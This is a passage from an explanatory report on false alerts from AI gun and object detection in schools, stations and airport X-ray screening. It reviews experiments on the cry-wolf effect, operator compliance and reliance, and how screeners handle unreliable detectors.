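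When the software flags an object, Omnilert's monitoring service reviews the image and either discards it or sends an alert to the schools. The district's safety staff then cancel the alert or validate it, which means notifying the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the inspector general's figures for the two years to November 2025. The monitoring service discarded 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the 4% sent to the schools, fewer than 1% required notifying the police.

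Multiplying the two shares gives the result for the whole system:

**4% × 1% = 0.04%**

Fewer than one flag in 2,500 therefore needed the police. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and each alert represents about 25 flags.

The monitoring service works like the tiers of baggage screening described earlier. If it removed no flag that needed the police, it raised the share of alerts needing them 25-fold, from under 0.04% to under 1%. The service spared school staff most of the false alerts, but they still received at least 99 alerts that did not need the police for each one that did. More stages also create more chances for confusion. At Kenwood High School, police with drawn guns confronted a student over an alert that staff had already cancelled, as a later section describes.

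ZeroEyes, another company that sells gun detection for cameras, also has people review images before it alerts a customer. Counting only the alerts that reach customers understates how often either company's software is wrong, because it leaves out the flags that reviewers rejected.

In 2026, the schools in Hempfield, Pennsylvania, switched off their weapon detector, which used Wi-Fi signals. Most districts that keep such systems need people to check the alerts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts and found that four used AI on camera footage and three used AI walk-through scanners. According to the study, none of these systems was completely accurate, so a person has to verify every alert. A walk-through scanner needs at least two staff per lane, and for most districts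 the cost of staff was the main obstacle to using weapon detectors.

### What counts as a false alert?

The students whom police detained at Kenwood are suing Omnilert and allege that more than 99% of alerts in Baltimore County were false. The inspector general found that more than 99% did not require the police. Matthews points out that the software was not necessarily wrong each time, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Software and people looking at the same picture often cannot tell a good replica from a real gun.

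The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as taking a puddle for a bag. An operational false positive is a correct detection of something that does not matter, such as a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a suitcase that appears alone in the picture while its owner waits just out of frame. The software has correctly reported what the camera shows, but an operator still has to check.

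The share of false alerts depends heavily on the definition. During the Olympics the SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 (62%) were mistakes. Another 81 were correct detections of cleaning equipment, and the other 21 were relevant to security. If irrelevant detections also count as false, the share rises to 92%. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that SNCF operators handled 1,012 alerts of all types, of which the SNCF judged 357 (35%) to be relevant.

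An engineer needs the number of technical mistakes, because retraining the software may fix them. The broader count of alerts that needed no action may matter more to the person who answers them. A supervisor who has seen hundreds of correct alerts about paper cups learns that alerts seldom need a response, just as they would if there had been no cups. An alert about a realistic toy gun may have a different effect, because the person checking it can see why it was raised. The Willesden Green trial gave supervisors separate buttons for mistakes, correct alerts that needed no action and alerts that needed action, but TfL's review gives an overall share only for the mistakes.

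### Why are misses rarely known?

To count misses, someone has to find the threats that the software did not flag. For cameras, that means watching all the footage or staging events to see whether the software flags them. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on at least a sample of the footage, but only some operators made any, and only occasionally. The SNCF designed a measure of how many relevant events its software caught but did not have time to use it. It did, however, compare the alerts with incidents reported to its command centre, and found no relevant event that the software had missed on the cameras and dates in question.

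At Vaires-sur-Marne, the committee saw the software detect two police patrols that had entered a monitored area. Nobody had checked whether it had missed any others, so the committee asked the police to find out. The police found that there had been only those two. The software had therefore detected every patrol, but two are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

To look for misses, TfL's team staged events and watched several hours of recordings for fare dodgers the software had overlooked. After the developers retrained the software on those cases, it raised far more fare-dodging alerts. The earlier count had therefore been low partly because the software had missed fare dodgers. TfL's review does not include the share of fare dodgers the software caught before or after retraining.

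Misses are even harder to find at a school entrance. If a scanner misses a student's gun and the student never takes it out, nobody learns of it. A year without a detected gun in Baltimore could mean that nobody brought one or that the scanners missed some. People tend to learn of misses only after something goes wrong. The lawsuit over the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, for example, alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun.

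A gun can get into a building because the scanner missed it or because a guard wrongly cleared the alert. ArcaMax reports that two men took firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground even though it was using Evolv scanners. To tell whether the scanner or the guard failed in such a case, an operator needs a record of each alert and how the guard resolved it.

### Do the counts show that staff discount alerts?

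None of these records tracks whether individual staff respond less after a run of false alerts. TfL came closest by tracking acknowledgements and response times, but its review gives no monthly figures for the decline and does not separate supervisors who had seen many false alerts from those who had seen few. The French evaluators recorded discouragement among officers, but not how it affected their work. The figures from Baltimore City and Baltimore County cover the alerts and their outcomes, but not how carefully people checked the alerts.

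The counts therefore measure how many false alerts people receive, which should produce the cry-wolf effect, but they do not measure the effect itself. The effect would also be hard for an outsider to see at a school entrance. Staff are supposed to search after every alert, so someone who expects to find another laptop may still open the bag but search it more quickly, and an alert log would record that search in the same way as a thorough one.

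## Do people respond less to alerts that are usually false, and is that a mistake?

In laboratory experiments, people who can't check an alarm respond to it less often or more slowly when most alarms are false. People who can check usually do, even when nine alarms in ten are false, though some start ignoring alarms when their other work increases. Ignoring an alarm that is usually false is often sensible for the person who has to answer it, but it can still be a serious mistake for the people the alarm is supposed to protect.

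### How often do people respond to unreliable alarms?

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with coloured lights and alarm sounds from aircraft cockpits. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, so when 25% of alarms were true, they responded to about 25% of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or to none.

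In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation the paper is based on, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often, how fast and how accurately students responded, but only modestly.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliabilities. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container, and a green light a good one. The students could send the container back or let it pass, but could not check whether the light was right.

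The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's actual record.

By the last 100 containers, students whose alarms were 10% true responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were 70% or 90% true responded to almost all. At the lower reliabilities, many students were not probability matching, although the averages looked like it. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them.

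Bliss and colleagues found far fewer people who responded to all alarms or none. A later review by Bliss, which Manzey and colleagues cite, suggests one reason. In experiments where participants could check the alarm, 0–12% responded this way, compared with up to 52% where they could not.

False alarms can also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) rewarded participants for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true, and usually responded slowly when few were. In between, response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were fast when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when only 25% were.

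### What changes when people can check the alarm?

Manzey and colleagues' other three experiments are closer to surveillance, because a guard who gets a camera alert can usually look at the picture. In the second experiment, 80 students did the same work but could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

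The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time, just two ignored more than half of them. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were true 90% of the time. Students with the least reliable alarms made the correct decision on 98% of them, the highest rate of any group, because they checked nearly every one. Those whose alarms were true 70% of the time more often acted without checking, and made the correct decision on 82%.

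This checking reduced the number of chemical orders students completed. When half or fewer of their alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer orders than students in the first experiment, who could not.

Under the experiment's scoring, the students with the least reliable alarms checked too often. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so catching a faulty container instead of letting it pass gained four points. If an alarm had a 10% chance of being true, checking it rather than ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average. Spending eight seconds ordering chemicals instead was worth a little over one point at the pace of the first experiment. Checking therefore lost points on average when the chance was 10% and roughly broke even at 30%.

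Manzey and colleagues noticed that when 90% of alarms were true, many students acted without checking and accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when 10% were true, they would not accept the same risk of passing a bad one. Both mistakes counted equally in the scoring, but the students may have felt that a miss was worse in a chemical plant, or that ignoring an alarm was harder to excuse than obeying it.

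Making the check harder changed little. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked slightly less often, but only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a bigger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to change the plant's coolant. When only 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% or 50% were true, checking was still the most common response.

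These results suggest that a guard with time to look at each picture will usually look, but one who also has to write the shift log and answer the radio may stop looking if nearly all the alerts are false. The experiments recorded whether students opened a display that always gave a clear answer, so they can't show whether people look less carefully at an ambiguous picture when they expect a false alarm.

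### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. If false alarms also reduced reliance, a guard would spend more time watching the live feeds between alerts and get less benefit from the software. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went outside its safe range, which the students had to report.

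Three of the four groups had spoken alerts. One group's alerts were perfect. Another's caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% were true. The third group's were always true but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Help with the gauge | Time to report a failure after a true alert | Sensitivity (d′) of the student's final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (same trials, without an alert) | 3.03 |
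| Perfect alerts | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alerts with many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Alerts with many misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

False alarms made the students slower and less accurate than students with no alerts. But they did not usually ignore the alerts. They reported a failure after 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently reading the gauge before deciding. Misses had no measurable effect on how quickly students responded when an alert sounded.

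False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Students in the false-alarm group could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, because their alerts never missed a failure. But even before any alert or failure, they controlled the joystick worse than students with perfect alerts did, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they may damage trust in the whole system.

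A simpler explanation is that the students were preparing for the next alert. An alert sounded in 72 of that group's 80 trials. If people know that an alert will almost certainly come within seconds, they may read the gauge early so that they are ready to judge it. Dixon and colleagues also consider this explanation. A guard who gets a few alerts an hour has much less reason to prepare this way.

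Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether the asymmetry would hold if the system made both kinds of error and both were equally easy to notice. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a task meant to resemble checking X-ray images of luggage. Before each grid, they saw a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

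The researchers measured how much each cue changed the amount of evidence students needed before reporting a threat, compared with rounds without cues. Changing the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on how students treated red cues. But students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct and did not when 75% were, although 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. The asymmetry therefore held, and could not easily be explained by a difference in how visible the system's mistakes were.

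Other experiments have not found the asymmetry. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students could check both alarms and green lights. Those whose alarms were 90% false and whose green lights were 98% right almost never checked a green light. When green lights were 93% right, students checked about 40% of them, so a few misses reduced reliance far more than many false alarms did. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that false alarms affected compliance but not reliance in 88 participants who answered signals during a simulated flight.

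The asymmetry is therefore unsettled. Misses reduce reliance in most of these experiments, but false alarms reduce it in only some. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is more consistent.

### How strong is the effect?

A moderate number of false alarms may do little harm, and lowering the alert threshold can be worth the extra false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to watch for possible collisions on a traffic display while doing a tracking task similar to flying. For one group of 12, the alert system produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. For another 12, the researchers lowered the threshold, so the system produced four false alarms for every miss and about 70% of alerts were true.

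The pilots who got more false alarms took about a second longer to respond in some conditions. But they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and did better at the tracking task. Waiting may have helped, because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer, but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They warn that the cry-wolf effect could be worse where well under half of alerts are true.

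Compliance does not always fall steadily as false alarms increase. In a recent driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored audible hazard cues once they included false alarms, in both the more and the less reliable condition. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates.

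The effect also appears when people make decisions about money. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment that gave participants advice about when to salt roads against ice. At the usual level of false alarms, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false. With nine more false alarms, participants trusted the advice less and made decisions that reduced their virtual earnings. The researchers concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people don't comply. Telling participants the probability of freezing (a graded warning, discussed in a later section) improved compliance more than reducing false alarms did.

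### Lost trust or saved effort?

One explanation for the cry-wolf effect is that people stop responding because false alarms make them lose trust in the system. In Meyer's expected-value account, people estimate how likely an alert is to be true and compare the likely benefit of responding with the time and effort it takes, so the effect doesn't require a loss of trust. Someone might think a detector is well made and still ignore it because its alerts are usually false and there is other work to do.

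The effect of workload fits the expected-value account well. When Manzey and colleagues gave some students an extra task, those students ignored more of the least reliable alarms. The extra task made the time needed for a check more valuable. A loss of trust alone would not explain the change, because the extra task did not make the alarms any less reliable.

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested the trust explanation more directly. They asked 56 students how reliable the alarms seemed and how much they trusted them, then recorded how often the students responded. If reliability affects responses through trust, students who report the same trust should respond about equally often, however reliable they think the alarms are.

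Students who thought the alarms were more reliable responded to them more often (a correlation of 0.65), and the link remained when the researchers took trust into account. Trust itself was less strongly correlated with responding (0.35). The participants match those in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment in number, sex and average age, so they are evidently the same students and should not count as a second sample.

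Students gave alarms the lowest trust ratings when half were true, and higher ratings when only 10% were true. Wiczorek and Manzey think the students may have been rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is wrong 90% of the time is quite predictable, but most people would not call it trustworthy. The students' answers to this one question about trust did not explain their behaviour, but trust may still have affected it.

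Later experiments found a larger role for trust. Chancey's *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* used a flight simulation with 44 participants and found that trust partly explained why a system's reliability affected how often people agreed with it, but not why it affected how fast they responded. Chancey and Handley later divided their participants into high-risk and low-risk groups and asked separately about different grounds for trust. False alarms affected compliance through trust, but when the researchers analysed the grounds separately, they found such effects only in the high-risk group.

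Trust may therefore matter more when a wrong decision has serious consequences, as it does for a guard looking for guns. The evidence is consistent with both explanations, since a person can lose trust in a detector and also have better things to do than answer it. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because restoring a guard's trust will not help much if the guard has no time to look.

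### When is it worth acting on an alert?

Meyer uses the example of a cockpit warning about ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. The pilot has to weigh the trouble of responding to a false warning against the danger of ignoring a true one. Suppose that *C* is the cost of a needless response and *L* is the extra loss from ignoring a real threat instead of responding to it. If the person knows nothing about the alert except its PPV, the average losses are:

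**Respond: (1 − PPV) × C**

**Ignore: PPV × L**

Responding is better when its average loss is smaller, which means when:

**PPV > C / (C + L)**

Manzey and colleagues scored both mistakes as equally bad, so by this rule it was worth responding only when more than half of alarms were true. In their first experiment, students whose alarms were 70% true responded at a much higher rate than those whose alarms were 50% true, as the rule predicts. Getty and colleagues also concluded that their participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards on offer. In both experiments, much of the cry-wolf effect was a reasonable response to the incentives.

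In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply a similar rule, which meteorologists call the cost–loss model, to Aesop's fable. The villagers stopped answering the boy when about two thirds of his cries were false, and Roulston and Smith take this as a sign that the villagers had not compared the costs and benefits. By the rule above, a cry with a one-in-three chance of being true was worth answering if losing the sheep was more than twice as bad as a wasted run up the hill.

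Under this rule, the right response can differ from person to person because the same mistake can harm one person more than another. In the Baltimore high-school trial described earlier, scanners found ten weapons in about 17,500 alerts, or one in 1,750. Suppose, for illustration, that the average weapon missed at a school door does as much harm as 10,000 needless searches. Most such weapons are never used, but a few do terrible damage. Searching after 1,750 alerts would then mean 1,749 needless searches but prevent harm equal to 10,000, so the school should search after every alert.

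Now suppose the guard at the door thinks only about the personal consequences. Each needless search lengthens the queue, annoys students and keeps the guard from other duties. Being blamed for a missed weapon would be as bad for the guard as 10,000 needless searches, but only one missed weapon in 20 is ever discovered. On average, missing a weapon is therefore as bad for the guard as 500 needless searches, but avoiding one miss takes 1,749 of them.

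| Whose costs count? | Needless search (C) | Missed weapon (L) | PPV needed to justify a search | Actual PPV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole school's | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | Search |
| The guard's own | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.06% | Wave the student through |

The guard in this example already understands the odds, so training in probability would not change the decision. If one in four missed weapons were later discovered, the guard's loss would rise to 2,500 and searching would become the better choice for the guard too. Real guards also care about the students' safety, which gives them more reason to search. Long queues and pressure from managers to keep people moving discourage searching.

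The rule also shows why looking at an alert is a separate decision from acting on it. Glancing at a camera picture takes a few seconds, while evacuating a station takes up thousands of people's time, so an alert that is far too unreliable to justify an evacuation may easily justify a glance. A glance is less useful, however, if the picture is so poor that the guard would probably not recognise a gun in it.

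### Why is probability matching a mistake?

Probability matching is not the best strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, because they respond to a true alarm in 56.25% of cases (75% × 75%) and ignore a false one in 6.25% (25% × 25%).

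| Alarms that are true | Best fixed response | Right with the best response | Right with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Respond to all | 90% | 82% |
| 75% | Respond to all | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Ignore all | 75% | 62.5% |
| 10% | Ignore all | 90% | 82% |

The table counts both kinds of mistake equally. If missing a threat is much worse than responding needlessly, responding to every alarm may be best even when only 10% are true. Matching is still never better than the best fixed response. If all alarms look alike, responding has the same average effect each time, so a person should always respond if that effect is good and never respond if it is bad.

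Some of Manzey and colleagues' students earned fewer points than they could have because they answered some alarms and ignored others. When 30% of alarms were true, these students responded to 47% of all alarms on average. If they chose at random, they would have been right about 51% of the time and earned about 5 points for every 100 alarms. Ignoring every alarm would have made them right 70% of the time and earned them 80 points.

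People match in many other tasks. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices among options even when this reduces the total reward. People often see patterns in random sequences, so they may believe they can guess which alarm will be real. Manzey and colleagues think some of their students were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and chose matching as a compromise.

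There is also a practical reason to answer an occasional alarm: a person who ignores every one may never discover that the detector has improved or that threats have become more common. This could apply to a guard whose software is regularly updated, but not to Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where the alarm's reliability was fixed and the students knew it.

When screeners can check the image behind each alert, they can be right to act on only a few alerts. If 4% of alerts are true and a screener opens 4% of the flagged bags, the screener may be choosing bags at random and missing nearly all the threats, or may be recognising every threat in the images and opening only those bags. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs to know which bags the screener opened as well as how many.

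In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants also erred in the other direction, adjusting only partly to how valid the warnings were and still responding to ones that carried no information. Such warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were built into the display that participants were judging. A box drawn around an object in an X-ray image is similarly built into the display, so it may influence a screener even after many false alerts.

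People may give too little weight even to good cues. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study saw both the picture and the cue, but would have done better by following the cue alone. In the groups with the best cues, the cues alone had a d′ of 3.03, while the students using them reached 2.05 in the first round with cues and 2.39 in the second.

### How far do these results apply to surveillance?

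Most of the participants were students, and the groups were often small. Dixon and colleagues had about eight students in each group, and Manzey and colleagues had between 10 and 16. The sessions were also short, whereas a guard may see false alerts from the same system for years. Manzey and colleagues' students worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, and Wickens and Colcombe's pilots took part for only three hours.

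Threats were also far more common in these experiments than in real life. Half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment contained a failure, and half of Wiczorek and colleagues' pictures contained the target. In Manzey and colleagues' least reliable condition, 5% of containers were faulty and one alarm in ten was true, so a student met a real fault every few minutes. In the Baltimore trial, only one alert in 1,750 was true, and a guard could work for months without seeing a real weapon. None of the experiments tested alarms nearly that unreliable. The results from busy students suggest that people would ignore more of such alarms, but the size of the effect is unknown.

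The incentives differed as well. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study could earn a bonus of up to €15 and knew exactly how many points they would lose for each mistake. They lost the same number for a false alarm as for a miss. Guards seldom know the consequences of a mistake so precisely. A missed gun can lead to deaths, which should make guards more willing to respond. But the students only had to click, while a guard may have to stop someone and search a bag, which takes longer and can lead to an argument.

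Professional screeners also have training, rules and regular tests that these students lacked. Their habits could make them more resistant to the cry-wolf effect, or years of false alarms could make them more prone to it, and we can't tell which from experiments on students.

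## How do airport screeners treat a detector that is often wrong?

Airport screeners recognise most of a detector's false alerts, but they also dismiss many true ones. In an experiment with 122 professional screeners, those using a detector that flagged 20% of harmless bags dismissed about half of its true alerts on explosives that are hard to recognise. These screeners caught fewer of those explosives than the detector flagged.

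### How do screeners check a cabin bag?

A checkpoint screener checks an X-ray image of each cabin bag for guns, knives and explosives. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image. If something looks suspicious, a colleague tests the bag for traces of explosive or opens it.

Detection software draws a red frame around anything in the image that might be explosive. In most countries, according to CASRA, every bag with a red frame then goes to the further search, a procedure called automated decision. Some countries use on-screen alarm resolution, which lets the first screener dismiss the alert if the framed object looks harmless. This avoids many needless searches, since the software flags between 6% and 20% of bags and searching a fifth of all bags would slow the checkpoint too much. Screeners can discount an alert only if they are allowed to dismiss it, so most of the experiments use on-screen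 alarm resolution.

Screeners can judge some alerts more easily than others, depending on what the bag contains. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires, and trained screeners recognise these parts well. A bare explosive, which is the charge alone, is harder to recognise because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material in an X-ray image. Someone could carry it through the checkpoint and add the other parts later.

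Threat image projection inserts stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. Together with undercover tests, it raises the share of images that show a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the technique and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. They warn that some inserted pictures look unrealistic. A screener who learned to spot the flaws could score well on the fake threats without being good at finding real ones.

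### What happened with three different detectors?

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested the 122 screeners on a simulated X-ray machine that showed each bag from two angles. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, but the software flagged only possible explosives. Two of the three simulated detectors were the low-threshold and high-threshold scanners from the earlier worked examples. The third was the low-threshold scanner switched on for only a quarter of bags, as an airport might do if it checked only the riskiest passengers and flights.

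| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were true (PPV) | Alerts screeners acted on (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| High threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Low threshold, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Switching the scanner off for three quarters of the bags removes true and false alerts in the same proportion. The part-time scanner therefore finds only a quarter as many explosives as the full-time one but has the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true. Screeners responded to alerts from the two scanners in much the same way, so compliance depended on how often an alert was true, not on how many explosives the scanner found.

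Accuracy would again have been a poor guide. At the experiment's base rate of around 9%, the part-time scanner classifies about 88% of bags correctly and the full-time one 81%. Huegli and colleagues concluded that sensitivity (d′) and PPV together describe a detector better than accuracy alone.

The screeners acted on true alerts more often when the bag contained a complete bomb than when it contained a bare explosive. With the low-threshold scanner, they dismissed about half of the true alerts on bare explosives, which the researchers call a strong cry-wolf effect.

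### Does low compliance mean that screeners discount alerts?

Compliance in the experiment was close to the PPV for all three detectors, which looks like the probability matching described in the previous section. But an ideal screener's compliance would also equal the PPV. If 30 alerts in 100 are true, a screener who recognises every threat acts on exactly those 30. Much worse screeners can have the same compliance:

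| Screener (100 alerts, 30 of them true) | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every threat | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Recognises half of the threats | 15 | 15 | 30% |
| Chooses bags at random | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Screeners can also comply more with a better detector partly because more of its alerts are true. Suppose a screener acts on 70% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, whichever scanner is in use. Compliance would be 28% with the low-threshold scanner and 40% with the high-threshold one. In the experiment, it rose from 28% to 48%. On these assumptions, 12 of the 20 percentage points would require no change in the screeners' attitude to alerts.

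The dismissed true alerts are therefore better evidence of discounting. CASRA reports that screeners ignored true alerts especially when they used the low-threshold scanner, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

A screener who expects a false alert may dismiss a true one after barely looking at the framed area, and only this is the cry-wolf effect in the strict sense. Another screener may study the area and still see only what looks like cheese or soap. Both mistakes are most likely with bare explosives, and the experiment can't separate them because it recorded screeners' decisions but not how carefully they looked.

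A screener who is still unsure after looking carefully should send the bag for a search if missing an explosive would be bad enough. By the cost rule in the previous section, searching every bag that the experiment's low-threshold scanner flagged would be worthwhile if missing an explosive were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless search. Anyone would put the ratio far higher for a bomb on an aircraft.

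The screeners acted on true alerts more often than on false ones, so they were not dismissing alerts at random. They also cleared most of the false alerts from the low-threshold detector. It flagged four times as many harmless bags as the other two detectors, but screeners in all three groups sent a similar share of harmless bags for a search, only slightly more than screeners with no software. Letting screeners dismiss alerts therefore benefits an airport worried about queues.

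### Is the screener better with the machine than either is alone?

How screeners treat a detector that is often wrong depends on whether they can recognise the threat without help. Screeners in the three-detector experiment caught between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, even with the part-time scanner, which flagged only 21% of them. They were good at finding these bombs themselves, so a poor detector did little harm.

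Bare explosives gave the opposite result. The low-threshold scanner flagged 86% of them. If screeners acted on half of those and found every explosive the scanner missed, they would have caught about 57%. The software still helped, because screeners had trouble finding bare explosives by themselves, but screeners using the software did worse than the software alone.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners at two international airports. Screeners either worked without software, used it and resolved its alarms on screen, or had every flagged bag sent automatically to a further search. Detection was best with automatic searches, but slightly more bags were searched needlessly.

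The software helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they were already good at finding complete bombs. Screeners with less than a year in the job got better at finding both. The screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with such software, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

#### Bombs inside laptops

Some airports let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how this affects screeners' use of alerts. They analysed results from 98 of the 100 screeners they recruited. All the bombs, guns and knives were hidden inside laptops or other electrical goods, such as kettles. One group saw the electronics in separate trays without alert software, a second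 saw them in trays with the software, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the software.

Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so 26% of its alerts were true.

| Screeners with software | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alerts acted on | 13% | 8% |
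| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

These figures imply that screeners caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, whereas the software alone flagged 75%. In trays, screeners with software still caught more bombs than those without it. They also sent nearly twice as many harmless images for a search, though fewer than the software flagged.

Overall compliance can be misleading. Screeners who saw the electronics in trays acted on about 25% of all alerts, almost exactly the share that were true, but they dismissed 42% of the true alerts.

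The red frames influenced the screeners. When bags contained electronics, they reported 46% of the bombs that had a frame and 18% of those without one. The framed bombs may have been easier to see. But the size of the gap suggests that screeners gave the alerts some weight, and that they considered many of the alerts they dismissed rather than ignoring them.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses among unflagged bombs to too much reliance on the software. That is plausible, but the same screeners detected guns and knives well, even though the software never put a frame on those images. A bomb built into a laptop has few visible parts, so screeners might have missed it anyway. No group screened electronics inside bags without the software, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relying on the software from the difficulty of the task in that condition.

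How much the screeners said they trusted the software was not reliably related to how often they acted on its alerts (correlation −0.11). This is further evidence that asking people how much they trust a detector is a poor way to predict what they will do with its alerts.

### Do experience and convincing false alerts matter?

Experienced people may agree with a detector more than novices do, even if they need it less. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared how 30 certified screeners and 31 students searched for guns and knives. Half of each group had software they could set to give no alert, warn about the bag in general, or frame the suspicious object.

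The software improved the students' detection but not the screeners'. Both groups reported similar trust in it, yet the screeners complied with its alerts and relied on the absence of alerts more than the students did.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the software to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide. The screeners may also have complied more often simply because they were better at finding weapons. Half of the images contained a weapon, and the software always gave an alert when one was present. It made equal numbers of false alarms and miscues, so about four in five alerts were on bags that contained a weapon. Anyone better at finding weapons would therefore agree with the alerts more often, even if they ignored them.

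Screeners' responses may also depend on what the software mistakes for a threat. They can easily dismiss a frame around a pair of socks, but may think less of the software for the mistake. Framing a pen that resembles a knife is a more understandable error, but also more likely to fool the screener. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this with 120 psychology students in *Some cues are more equal than others*. They expected students to perform better when false alerts were implausible, but to trust the software less.

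The paper's abstract is unclear about whether plausible or implausible false alerts do more harm. It reports lower performance and higher compliance when the false alerts were implausible, but recommends training to reduce the harm from plausible ones. The experiment therefore only weakly supports making false alerts either more or less convincing. Explaining to students why the software might fail slowed them down and did not improve their detection.

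### Can a wrong mark hide a real weapon?

An alert can do harm even when the bag contains a weapon, if it marks a harmless spot instead of the weapon. This is called a miscue. If the software draws a frame around a block of cheese in a bag that also contains a knife, the screener may check the cheese, decide that the alert is false and clear the bag without finding the knife.

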